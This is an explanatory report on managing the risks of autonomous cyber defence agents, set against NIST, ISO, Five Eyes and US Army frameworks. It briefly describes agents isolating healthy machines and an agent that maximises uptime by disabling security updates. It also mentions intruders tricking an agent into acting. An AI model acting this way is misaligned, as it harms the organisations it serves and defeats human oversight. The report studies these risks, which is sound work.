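# Managing the Risks of Autonomous Cyber Defence

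## What autonomous cyber defence is and why it adds risk of its own

In autonomous cyber defence, software defends a network by choosing and carrying out responses without a human approving each one. This software, called a defence agent, monitors the network's machines and traffic. If it concludes that an attack is under way, it might cut a laptop off from the rest of the network or cancel a stolen password. Anything the agent does to the defended system is called a response action.

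Security software has long taken simple actions on its own. Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, drop connections automatically, and orchestration tools have run prewritten response scripts for years, as Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the consultancy Dariel, points out in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026). Newer systems can also gather evidence from several places and choose between possible actions. Defenders want this ability mostly for speed. Google says that people cannot respond fast enough to machine-speed attacks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, though Google also sells products meant to solve this problem.

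### Detection, action and four disagreements

The fullest attempt to define the term is by Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by the research centres CETaS (The Alan Turing Institute, London) and CSET (Georgetown University, Washington). After 23 interviews in Britain, the United States and Australia, they concluded that the term "means markedly different things to different people". They separate autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (responding to attacks and protecting the network). Researchers have mostly worked on detection. In the study's literature review, machine-learning applications to detection outnumbered those to response by five to one.

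Their example of why action matters is HermeticWiper, malicious software that stops computers from starting, which Russia released in Ukraine the night before the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published how to identify it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. Letting an agent act also adds risk, because its mistakes change the network itself, whereas a detector's mistakes waste an analyst's time or miss an intrusion.

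Lohn and colleagues define autonomous cyber defence as systems that "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". Those qualities are good goals, but including them in the definition would exclude an agent that isolated the wrong server, which is the kind of failure people need to discuss. A plainer definition leaves open whether the actions are safe, proportionate or effective.

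*Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the American edition published by CSET, finds that definitions differ on four points and takes a position on each: the agent's tasks, the boundaries around it, its authorisation to act and the role left to people. It defines the tasks broadly, from hardening systems in advance and planting decoys to response and recovery. The agent works only within the organisation's own network and does not attack outward. It may take high-stakes decisions without prior approval, provided it stays within authorised bounds. People design, test, operate and audit the agent but no longer direct individual tasks. Most of the people consulted for the paper thought partial autonomy was a necessary step towards this. A tool that only blocks known malicious domains would be at the opposite extreme on nearly every point, but its vendor may still call it autonomous, so a buyer learns little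 from the word until the vendor has explained where the tool stands on all four.

### One ransomware alert, from detection to restoration

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) divides the response to an intrusion into analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. An invented case shows what an agent does at each stage.

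At ten past two in the morning, monitoring software on a laptop in an accounts department detects that an unfamiliar program has rewritten four hundred files in a minute. After this detection, the agent begins its analysis by pulling the laptop's activity records and the login records. It finds that the laptop has just contacted a domain listed as malicious, and that the same user account opened a session on a file server ten minutes earlier. Slankamenac estimates in IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering this kind of information before making a judgement.

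The agent then contains the attack within seconds. It isolates the laptop, revokes the account's credentials, closes its open sessions and blocks the domain at the firewall. It eradicates the attack by stopping the malicious program, quarantining the file that launched it and patching the flaw that let it in. Recovery takes longer. The agent restores the encrypted files from a backup made before the infection, checks them, issues new credentials and reconnects the laptop.

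Every step above would look the same to the agent if the unfamiliar program were a disk-encryption tool that the IT department had rolled out overnight, the domain were on the list by mistake, and the session on the file server were the payroll run. The agent's response would then be false containment, which is a response action against legitimate activity mistaken for an attack. Reversing an action to restore the previous working state is called rollback, and it is sometimes easy. Reconnecting a laptop, for example, takes a moment. But restoring a backup may overwrite the day's work, and rollback can't undo a missed payroll deadline.

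### How an agent chooses

A fixed playbook is a list of conditions and responses that people wrote beforehand. For example, one rule might be to isolate any laptop that contacts a listed domain. The agent matches what it observes against the conditions and carries out the corresponding response, without reasoning at the time of the attack. The great advantage is that a reviewer can read the whole playbook before anyone switches it on, but an attack that its writers did not foresee matches none of its conditions. The classification in *COHORT* (2026) includes a close relative, the planning-based agent, which assembles its sequence of actions on the spot from its goals and a model of the network's current state.

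A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. Its designers build a simulated network, or "gym", in which an attacker repeatedly breaks in. After each of the agent's actions, a reward function scores the result, and a training program adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The product is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does, usually stored in the weights of a neural network. The reward function reflects the designers' view of harm, and it has consequences that they may never have spelled out. Suppose they deduct ten points for leaving an infected machine connected and one point for isolating a healthy one. If *p* is the chance that the machine is infected, leaving it connected loses 10*p* points on average and isolating it loses 1 − *p*. A well-trained agent will therefore, in effect, isolate any machine whose chance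 of infection is above one in eleven, even though nobody set that threshold explicitly.

The gyms have also been small. Lohn and colleagues counted thirteen simulated computers and 158 possible defensive actions in the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition for such agents. The winning entry considered only 36 of those actions. They calculate that ten real computers, with ten programs each and ten security settings per program, would give a thousand possible actions.

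A language-model agent uses a large language model instead of a playbook or a trained policy. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, describe its work as a loop of up to eight stages. The agent takes in the task, retrieves relevant information, reasons about it, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and reflects before repeating the loop. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives an example of this loop using a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters. The agent reads system logs, infers the state of the network, forms a conjecture about the attack, simulates the outcomes of different responses and issues one of them. It revises the conjecture when the real outcome differs from the simulated one. The paper reports recovery up to 23% faster than with frontier language models, on incident logs from earlier publications.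 Logs of real incidents are reasonable for measuring recovery, but because every log in the set records an attack, they are poorly suited to estimating how often the agent would isolate a healthy machine.

A language model can also explain its actions in words, which a reinforcement-learning policy cannot, and *COHORT* treats this as a way to address the opacity of such policies. However, a fluent explanation does not prove that the stated reason produced the action. *PocketAgents* (2026) considers it unsafe to let a model operate enforcement tools directly or to turn its free-form text into network changes. Instead, the model submits structured reports that a separate layer checks.

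Builders can combine these methods. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a fixed response for known threats, because that is fast, and passes cases that need context to a language model. They tested it against seven attack chains on two live test networks that joined office computers to industrial equipment, and report that it successfully defended against credential theft, repeated compromise and attacks on physical processes.

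### From NATO's vehicles to language models

The idea of an agent that fights back on its own developed in the military. In 2016 NATO set up a research task group, IST-152, on intelligent autonomous agents for cyber defence. The same year DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers attacked and defended one another without human help and with almost no machine learning. Those computers found and fixed flaws in software, whereas IST-152 wanted an agent that would find and defeat malware already inside a friendly system.

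The worry that autonomous cyber defence adds risk is about as old as the concept. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports the discussions at the group's workshop in Prague in October 2017. They included a warning that autonomous agents would probably bring "whole new classes of errors" into critical systems, whose procedures guard against the errors that people make.

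The group's main product was a design for an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) starts from a single military platform, such as a vehicle or a drone, with at least one computer that malware has entered or may have entered. The platform cannot contact an expert, because the enemy is jamming its communications or because it must keep radio silence. Any crew aboard lack the skills and time to fight malware, so the agent has to deal with it alone.

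It does so through five functions. It senses its surroundings and identifies their state; it plans and selects actions; it executes them and monitors the effects; it collaborates with other agents when it safely can; and it learns. In the group's hypothetical example, malware passes from maintenance equipment into a parked vehicle and begins to probe the other onboard systems. The agent on the first system notices the probing and alerts the other agents. When the malware reaches the system that handles battle information, an agent there detects an unauthorised change to a configuration file. The agent on the radio system then refuses all configuration changes, and the agents isolate their systems from one another and start recovery. Kott and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no agent they knew of with such capabilities was available.

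They also acknowledged that the agent could disable important programs or corrupt data, even though it is allowed to delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides and under rules of engagement. They weighed this risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, extends the argument to self-driving cars and industrial robots and calls the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". By 2023, Australian, American, British and Canadian defence bodies had built training environments, or "gyms", for reinforcement-learning agents, but Lohn and colleagues found that year that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use.

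Language models then changed what people were building. A survey by Shahriar and colleagues of 274 papers on agents in security finds that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, whose designers often require human approval. Companies have followed the researchers. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, from November 2026, offers customers a reference architecture for "governed, agentic defense". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, it says that defenders can do much with AI but cannot use it in the same way attackers can. One reason is that an attacker loses very little when a tool crashes a server, while the defender, who owns the server, bears the damage.

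### The test is net benefit

Risk managers describe a risk by its likelihood, the probability that an event happens in some period, and its consequence, the harm it would cause. A control is any measure that lowers either one, such as a backup or a trained night shift. Residual risk is what remains after the controls are in place, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. For a system that needs formal permission to operate, that person is the authorising official. Slankamenac describes the same duty in business terms, saying that leadership must identify which processes can tolerate an agent that acts at once. Leadership must also accept that some of the agent's actions, "maybe one or two percent" by this practitioner's rough guess, will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand.

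A defence agent is a security control, but it can also do harm, from stopping a service to injuring people. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* that this is true even where manual defence is too slow to be an alternative. In the risk chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), they and Haley Dozier acknowledge that the new risks may be greater than those the agent is meant to reduce. This admission carries some weight because Kott led the work on the NATO architecture and thinks such agents are necessary.

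An autonomous agent is justified only if it reduces losses from attacks by more than the losses it adds. Suppose a firm estimates that it has a 10% chance each year of a serious ransomware attack, which would cost it £2 million. Its expected loss is £200,000 a year. An agent that contains attacks early cuts the cost of an attack to £500,000 and the expected loss to £50,000, saving £150,000 a year. But the agent also sometimes halts the ordering system by mistake, which costs £60,000 each time. With two such mistakes a year, the firm is £30,000 better off before paying for the agent, and someone must accept a residual risk of £170,000, of which £120,000 comes from the agent's mistakes. With three mistakes, the firm is £30,000 worse off. These figures are invented, but the result does depend on how often the agent makes mistakes, and records of past attacks do not provide that number.

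Whether an autonomous agent is worth its risk also depends on what would happen without it. On a military vehicle whose communications are jammed, the alternative may be no defence at all, and even a clumsy agent can be better than that. An office with an analyst on call has a better alternative, and so does a firm whose fixed playbook already isolates laptops. The military case for AICA does not transfer to either of them without new figures for those settings.

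People can also serve as a control on the agent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. One system can use both, such as approval for actions on a server and supervision for those on a laptop. Approval can bring back the delay the agent was meant to remove, and someone must be awake to give it at night. Supervision keeps the speed but gives the person only seconds to understand what is happening. Kott doubts that anyone can usefully step in at that pace, and would have supervisors deliberately adjust the agent's goals and constraints while it runs.

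## Applying enterprise risk management to a defence agent

Most large organisations have a procedure for deciding whether to switch on a new system, and a defence agent has to go through it too. The best-known such procedure is the Risk Management Framework (RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must follow it, the Pentagon is replacing its own version, and many companies borrow from it. Its seven steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

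A hypothetical wholesaler with 300 servers and 600 employees wants an agent that may isolate any server when it concludes that an intruder controls it. The most sensitive is the identity server, which checks every employee's password and issues the credentials that other systems accept. If the agent isolates this server by mistake, employees can't log in, and the engineers who would have to reconnect it may be locked out too.

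### Seven steps for one agent

To prepare, the wholesaler names the people responsible, writes down how much risk it will tolerate and draws a boundary around the system it intends to authorise. A boundary around the agent's own software leaves out nearly everything the agent can damage, because each of the 300 servers belongs to another part of the business. The RMF lets an organisation authorise a protection once, as a "common control", and have many systems rely on it. The agent could serve as a common control, but departments that rely on it would also take on its mistakes, whereas those that rely on a shared backup service mostly gain protection. The wholesaler therefore needs the server owners' agreement and an inventory of the servers the agent may touch.

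Categorisation produces a description of the system and a rating of low, moderate or high for the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The highest of the three normally sets the overall rating. A defence agent should also take the highest rating of any server within its reach. For example, an agent that stores only activity logs, and that the firm could manage without for a day, might rate as low on its own data and uptime. If it can stop the identity server, whose availability rates as high, the agent should rate as high too. Removing the identity server from the list of servers the agent can act on could lower the rating, and may be the cheapest safety measure available.

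The select step starts from a baseline, a standard set of controls for each rating, drawn from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. It ends with a security plan that adapts the baseline to the system. The agent is one of the controls protecting the servers, but it also needs controls of its own, such as minimal privileges, logs it cannot alter and an off switch. The catalogue includes a control that automatically disables a system after a security violation, with a caution that this may conflict with plans for keeping the business running. The firm can settle that conflict once if it writes a fixed rule, but with an agent the conflict can come up at every decision.

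Implementation produces working controls and a record of how engineers configured them. An instruction to "isolate only compromised servers" is a weak control, because the agent itself judges which servers are compromised. A limit is much firmer when something outside the agent enforces it, such as a network controller that rejects commands to isolate servers not on an approved list. The record should also specify the version of the model or trained policy, the prompt, the tools the agent can call and the data it reads.

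Next, an assessor examines the documents, interviews staff, tests the controls and reports the weaknesses. A firewall rule that works in a test will keep working the same way, but an agent's verdict depends on the evidence, and a language model may reach different verdicts on identical evidence. The assessor therefore has to report an error rate for the agent. Suppose the agent is tested on 300 harmless cases and wrongly isolates nothing. Its true error rate could still be 1%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300). At that rate, an agent that judges 2,000 harmless alerts a year would isolate about twenty healthy servers.

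The authorising official, perhaps the chief operating officer, receives the plan, the assessor's report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official either refuses authorisation or accepts the residual risk and grants an authorisation to operate, usually with conditions. Authorising the agent, unlike authorising a file store that people will use, means approving many future decisions that no person will make, so the conditions matter a great deal. They form the agent's operating envelope, setting which servers, hours and response actions are permitted and when a person must approve.

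Monitoring produces status reports, repeat assessments and, after an important change, a new authorisation decision. The agent can change when its vendor updates the model, and its surroundings can change when, for example, the wholesaler opens a warehouse whose overnight stock count is unlike anything in the agent's training data. The firm should decide beforehand which changes suspend the authorisation. It should also have a person check a sample of isolations, because a dashboard of "attacks contained" will count a false containment as a success.

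Incident response also does not suit a false containment well, because there is no intruder to find. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST workshop report's warning that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to update its incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

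### What the other frameworks add

The RMF centres on deciding whether a system is safe enough to operate. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, is broader. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect may be good or bad. An organisation sets its criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, and then chooses a treatment. It can avoid the risk, change its likelihood or consequences, share it, keep it, or take on more of it to pursue an opportunity. The standard also notes that a treatment can introduce new risks, as a defence agent does. Under ISO 31000 the wholesaler would compare the agent with a fixed playbook, a night shift and doing nothing. The standard is too general to determine which controls a server needs.

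NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) is a voluntary list of outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation compares the outcomes it achieves now with those it wants, which helps it avoid buying more than it needs. For example, an agent that only isolates servers helps contain incidents, but it doesn't help verify backups before the organisation restores from them, which is another CSF outcome.

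The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers questions that ordinary security reviews tend to skip, such as whether a system's outputs are valid and explainable. It also covers harm to people outside the organisation and calls for a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use.

The NIST IR 8286 series explains how a security team can report its risks to the board. Its main tool is the risk register, a list in which each entry describes a scenario, its likelihood and impact, the planned response and the person responsible for the risk. Managers can combine entries from different departments and compare them with risks such as fire or currency losses. If false containment has no entry, the security team can easily go on treating it as a tuning problem, even when the sales department bears the cost.

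### NIST's unfinished guidance on AI

None of these documents deals specifically with autonomous cyber defence, but NIST is working on two that would come closer. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add considerations for AI to the 106 detailed outcomes of the CSF. They divide the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. They give every outcome a priority in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), but acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

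Several of their suggestions on defence would suit the wholesaler. They propose human checks as well as confidence thresholds that indicate whether an AI output is reliable enough to act on. They want organisations to define triggers for rolling back an AI component and to be able to disable a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges quickly. After an incident, the defender should confirm the restored system's accuracy and false-positive rate before declaring operations normal.

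For the containment outcome itself, however, Megas and colleagues mostly describe AI that recommends steps to a response team. They mention that some teams are experimenting with agents that take defensive actions and check one another. The draft offers useful precautions for an agent that isolates servers on its own, but no worked-out procedure.

The profile is also still a draft, which NIST published in December 2025 and opened for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments. Three working sessions followed in April and May, and the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST is also revising the AI RMF.

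The second project would help at the select step. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a baseline for a particular use. NIST proposes five for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. It had aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it released an annotated outline covering predictive AI instead. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a page last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. For now, the wholesaler must adapt the catalogue itself.

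### Advice from five countries

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives more direct advice on agents. America's National Security Agency released it on 30 April, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*. The guidance focuses mainly on agents built on language models and sorts the risks into five groups.

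Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments that look legitimate in the logs. At the wholesaler, an intruder with no right to isolate a server could trick the agent into doing it. Design and configuration risks come from choices made before launch, such as checking permissions only at start-up, which lets the agent keep relying on an approval that is no longer valid.

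Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody wanted. For instance, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, which can spread one component's error to the rest. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to an outcome and nobody can work out from scattered logs which one caused the mistake. The groups overlap, and a single false containment could involve all five.

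The agencies recommend starting deployment with restricted access and low-risk tasks, then increasing autonomy in phases. Organisations should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to cut it back after failures. They should rate each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require prior human approval for high-impact ones. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The wholesaler might begin in shadow mode, where the agent runs on live data but only records what it would do. It could then let the agent isolate test servers, and later web servers that have spares, while requiring human approval throughout for any action on the identity server.

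The agencies also write that organisations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out isolating most company servers, and it is hard to reconcile with their advice on approving high-impact actions. They most likely mean that low-risk tasks are the limit for now and that the phases describe how to move beyond it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took that position in a July statement, calling agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but saying that autonomy should grow only as assurance matures.

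The agencies put reversibility and containing risk ahead of "efficiency gains", which is a harder problem for a defence agent. Caution makes a purchasing agent less efficient, but with a defence agent it also gives an attack more time, so the wholesaler has to count the added damage too.

### One entry in the risk register

Suppose the wholesaler has run its agent in shadow mode for six months. Once in that time, the agent would have isolated the main identity server because an administrator was resetting several hundred passwords. The firm now proposes to go live and writes the following entry. The figures are invented for this example.

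| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | False containment of the main identity server |
| Scenario | The agent mistakes legitimate administration for an intrusion and isolates the server. Staff cannot log in, and the firm stops taking orders. |
| Owner | Head of IT operations, who runs the identity service |
| Likelihood before controls | About twice a year, based on one event in six months of shadow mode |
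| Impact before controls | £160,000 per event: four hours' outage at £40,000 an hour |
| Controls | The network controller rejects any command to isolate an identity server unless the on-call engineer has approved it. A second identity server, which the agent cannot touch, can take over logins. Engineers hold an emergency account that works without either server, and test it monthly. |
| Cost of controls | £30,000 a year |
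| Residual likelihood | About once in five years, if the engineer wrongly approves one request in ten |
| Residual impact | £20,000 per event: half an hour to move logins to the second server |
| Residual risk | About £4,000 a year. The chief operating officer, as authorising official, accepts it for six months. |
| Review trigger | Any false containment of an identity server, or any mistaken request to isolate one; a change to the agent's model, prompt, policy or permissions; a change to either identity server; a failed test of the emergency account; otherwise, every three months |
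| Status | Open; controls in place |

The likelihood is the least reliable figure. One event in six months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from once in twenty years to eleven times a year. The firm also has no evidence for the assumption that the engineer wrongly approves one request in ten until it runs drills with false requests. A time limit on each isolation might reduce the impact further.

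The approval rule also delays the response to a real intruder. That risk needs its own entry, or the register will show the rule's benefit but not its drawback. The head of IT operations is a sensible owner for both risks, since this person is responsible for outages as well as break-ins. A head of security whose targets cover only break-ins would have less reason to worry about outages.

### What authorisation leaves undecided

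Suppose the official has also allowed the agent to isolate web servers without approval. The wholesaler has four, and its online shop needs at least one. At ten past two one morning, the agent has isolated three and concludes that an intruder controls the fourth as well. Isolating it would close the shop, but the agent has permission to do so, and the assessor may have tested that action.

The official decided months earlier that the agent may isolate web servers. Whether it should isolate this one right now depends on facts the official could not have known, such as how many others are offline and how many customers are halfway through an order. The RMF allows the authorisation to include a condition about this, but none of its seven steps takes place between the agent's decision and the action. Monitoring may only detect the mistake after the server has been isolated.

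The frameworks include some checks at the moment of action. SP 800-53 has controls that enforce access rules whenever a program makes a request. The five countries' agencies go further and ask for a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. They also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before execution. But a check limited to identity and permissions would allow the fourth isolation, because the right agent is using valid credentials to take a permitted action.

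The policy also has to account for the state of the network, and the agencies largely leave its content to the organisation. The wholesaler could require at least one web server to stay connected unless a person decides otherwise. To enforce that, the network controller would need a live count of connected web servers, and the wholesaler would have to decide what the controller does when the count is unavailable.

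## Applying military risk management to a defence agent

The wholesaler could estimate the cost of a mistaken isolation at £40,000 an hour, but a military unit has to measure the same mistake in failed missions and deaths. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, gave an example at a Washington conference in September 2026, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). He said that if an agent changes a network in a way he doesn't understand, he cannot accept the risk of it "severing communications while we've got troops in contact".

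Stanton said the military must automate its cyber work, but he objected to people releasing an agent without knowing what it does. He suggested using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to forecast the agent's effects. The Army is already pursuing agents through a task force at its cyber command and a request to industry called Project Griffin.

In military practice, a person in the chain of command accepts or refuses each risk and remains responsible even after handing the work to software. In the chapter on command in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, Arne Norlander quotes Admiral Hyman Rickover on responsibility: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you."

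### The Army's five steps for a vehicle out of contact

A hypothetical Army vehicle is leading a supply convoy to a unit that is short of ammunition. Three computers share its onboard network: one shows a map with the positions of friendly units, one runs the radio and one controls the engine. The enemy is jamming the radio, so the crew can't ask headquarters for help. A defence agent aboard may isolate any of the three computers.

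If malware has infected the map computer and the agent does nothing, the malware may reach the engine controller and strand the vehicle. If the agent isolates a healthy map computer, the crew may lose their way and drive into friendly artillery fire. Either mistake could end the mission and kill people.

The U.S. Army manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) sets out a cycle of five steps: identify the hazards, assess them, develop controls and make risk decisions, implement the controls, and supervise and evaluate. The cycle is meant to balance risk against the benefit to the mission. Commanders may take even high risks when the benefits exceed the losses, but should refuse any risk that does not contribute meaningfully to the mission.

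A hazard is a condition that could injure people, damage equipment or degrade the mission. Staff describe how it leads to harm as a source, a mechanism and an outcome, and keep asking why until they reach the original condition. Tripping and "the agent makes a mistake" are therefore not hazards, because each has an earlier cause. In the convoy example, mechanics installed new map software the night before (source), the agent doesn't recognise it and isolates the computer (mechanism), and the convoy gets lost (outcome). Asking why once more might reveal that nobody updates the agent's list of approved software, which is easy to fix.

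The staff also look for hazards in six areas: the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, the time available, and civilians. For this agent, they would note the jamming, the hills that block radio signals, the crew's lack of cyber training, and the civilian traffic on roads a lost convoy might take.

To assess a hazard, the staff estimate its probability and severity separately, then read the risk level from a matrix. An outcome is catastrophic if it includes death or mission failure.

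| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Army illustrates "frequent" with an event that will happen within about 500 exposures to the hazard, and "likely" with one that will happen within about 1,000. It isn't obvious what counts as an exposure for an agent. Suppose the agent judges 200 alerts on each mission and wrongly isolates the map computer once in 10,000 alerts. If the staff count each alert as an exposure, the mistake is rarer than "likely" and the risk is high at most. But the mistake happens once in 50 missions, so counting each mission as an exposure makes it "frequent" and the risk extremely high.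 The staff should count by missions here because the commander is deciding whether to send the convoy.

The matrix can also hide the agent's benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that malware would end one mission in 20 without the agent and one in 100 with it, while false containment would end one in 50. The agent then lowers the chance of losing the mission from 5% to about 3%. But all three risks count as frequent and catastrophic, so a commander reading only the labels would see one extremely high risk without the agent and two with it. Any matrix with such broad categories can have this problem. The manual tells soldiers to put judgement and experience above the codes, and to adopt a control with even a slight benefit if that benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

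In the third step, the staff look for controls, preferably ones that remove the hazard through engineering. A separate display that the agent cannot access could hold the last known positions of friendly units. A rule against installing software on the day of departure would be a weaker control. The crew could also practise reconnecting the map computer by hand. If these measures together cut the missions lost to false containment from one in 50 to one in 500, the total chance of losing the mission falls to about 1.2%.

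The commander then decides whether to accept the residual risk. Anyone who can't reduce a risk to a level the commander tolerates must refer the decision to a superior. The manual lets command policy and regulations determine who may approve each level of risk, so one brigade might let a captain accept medium risk and reserve extremely high risk for a general. Whoever approves the risk should also have the resources to put the controls in place. For example, a captain can order a drill but probably can't buy displays for every vehicle.

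When rank determines who accepts a risk, the decision may fall to a general who knows far less about the agent than the specialist who tested it. Norlander recommends that units using such agents follow the principles of high-reliability organisations, one of which is to value the people with the most relevant safety knowledge over more senior people. The general can still make the decision, but should see the specialist's own estimate of the error rate, without any softening by the staffs in between.

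A crew cut off from headquarters can't pass a decision up. The Army distinguishes deliberate risk management, with time for analysis, from real-time risk management, which may be no more than a quick mental or verbal check. An agent that isolates a computer in seconds leaves little time even for that check, so the commander has to decide the hard cases before departure. For example, an order might let the agent isolate the map computer freely while the convoy is parked, but allow it while the convoy is moving only if something on that computer is trying to reach the engine controller.

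Soldiers usually implement controls while preparing for the mission. They should know who does what, when, where and how, because the estimate of residual risk holds only if they carry out the controls. If the driver has never practised reconnecting the map computer, the drill shouldn't count towards the 1.2%.

The last step continues during and after the mission. The Army warns that soldiers grow complacent when a long-standing hazard has caused no recent harm. Even without the controls, the convoy's agent would have about a two-in-three chance of completing twenty missions without a false containment, and by then the crew may have stopped charging the spare display. Because the vehicle can't report while it is cut off, the unit needs to recover the logs afterwards and check the agent's isolations against what was really happening.

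One U.S. Army article argues that the Army's risk management process "is not working effectively" and that lack of education about it may be one reason. Another finds the model too focused on accidents to apply easily to large-scale combat. This second criticism matters for a defence agent because an enemy who learns what makes the agent isolate the map computer can make a rare accident frequent.

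### The Pentagon's new construct and the authorisation to operate

The convoy's commander accepts the risk of one mission, but someone else must first allow the agent onto a military network. The American procedure for doing so is changing. On 24 September 2025, the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presented it as the successor to the Pentagon's version of the RMF. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, said the older framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes" and delayed secure equipment.

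The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The DoD CIO's one-page chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches them to the RMF's seven steps in the same order. Design covers the first three steps, and each later phase covers one.

The construct's main novelty is in the onboard phase, which corresponds to authorisation. A cybersecurity service provider, an organisation certified to monitor and defend military networks, reviews the risk and checks the most important controls. It may then connect the system fully, or connect it only partly, with isolation, new sensors and a further risk review. Partial connection would suit an agent whose error rate is still uncertain. In the operations phase, automated dashboards and alerts track the risk, and a watch officer at the provider decides whether to disconnect a system that has become too dangerous.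 The chart thus assigns to a person the kind of decision a defence agent would make by itself.

Ten principles accompany the phases. Five concern how the Pentagon builds and checks systems: automation, critical controls, secure software development, continuous monitoring and authorisation, and assessments informed by real threats. The others are training, the ability to survive a cyberattack, shared services, up-to-date risk information for those who need it, and reciprocity, which means reusing one system's assessment for another. Reciprocity saves work but could mislead assessors when the system includes an agent, because a test on a truck with two computers doesn't establish how often the same agent would make mistakes on a ship with two hundred.

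Training may be the hardest principle to meet. In *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026), a Pentagon official says AI will become a required part of training for all Pentagon cybersecurity roles. The official also puts the shortage at 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. Meeting Stanton's condition that operators understand what an agent is doing depends on filling those posts with people who have that understanding.

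The construct still requires an authorisation to operate but changes the conditions for keeping it. Previously, an authorising official typically signed for a fixed term of up to three years. The Pentagon now wants authorisation to continue as long as monitoring shows that the risk remains acceptable. This suits an agent that may change during a fixed term, but it depends on a steady supply of data, which the convoy's vehicle can't send while the enemy is jamming its radio. An authorisation for that vehicle should specify how long the agent keeps its powers without contact and which ones it loses first.

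In July 2026, ten months after the announcement, the DoD CIO library still listed Instruction 8510.01, which applies the RMF to military systems, along with a guide to tailoring cybersecurity risk management for AI. The Pentagon was also still defining the providers on which the construct relies. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reports that a memorandum of 28 July gives them at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. Neither deadline is short enough to protect a convoy from an agent that makes a mistake in seconds. An official authorising an agent in late 2026 would be wise to satisfy the older instruction and add the construct's continuous monitoring.

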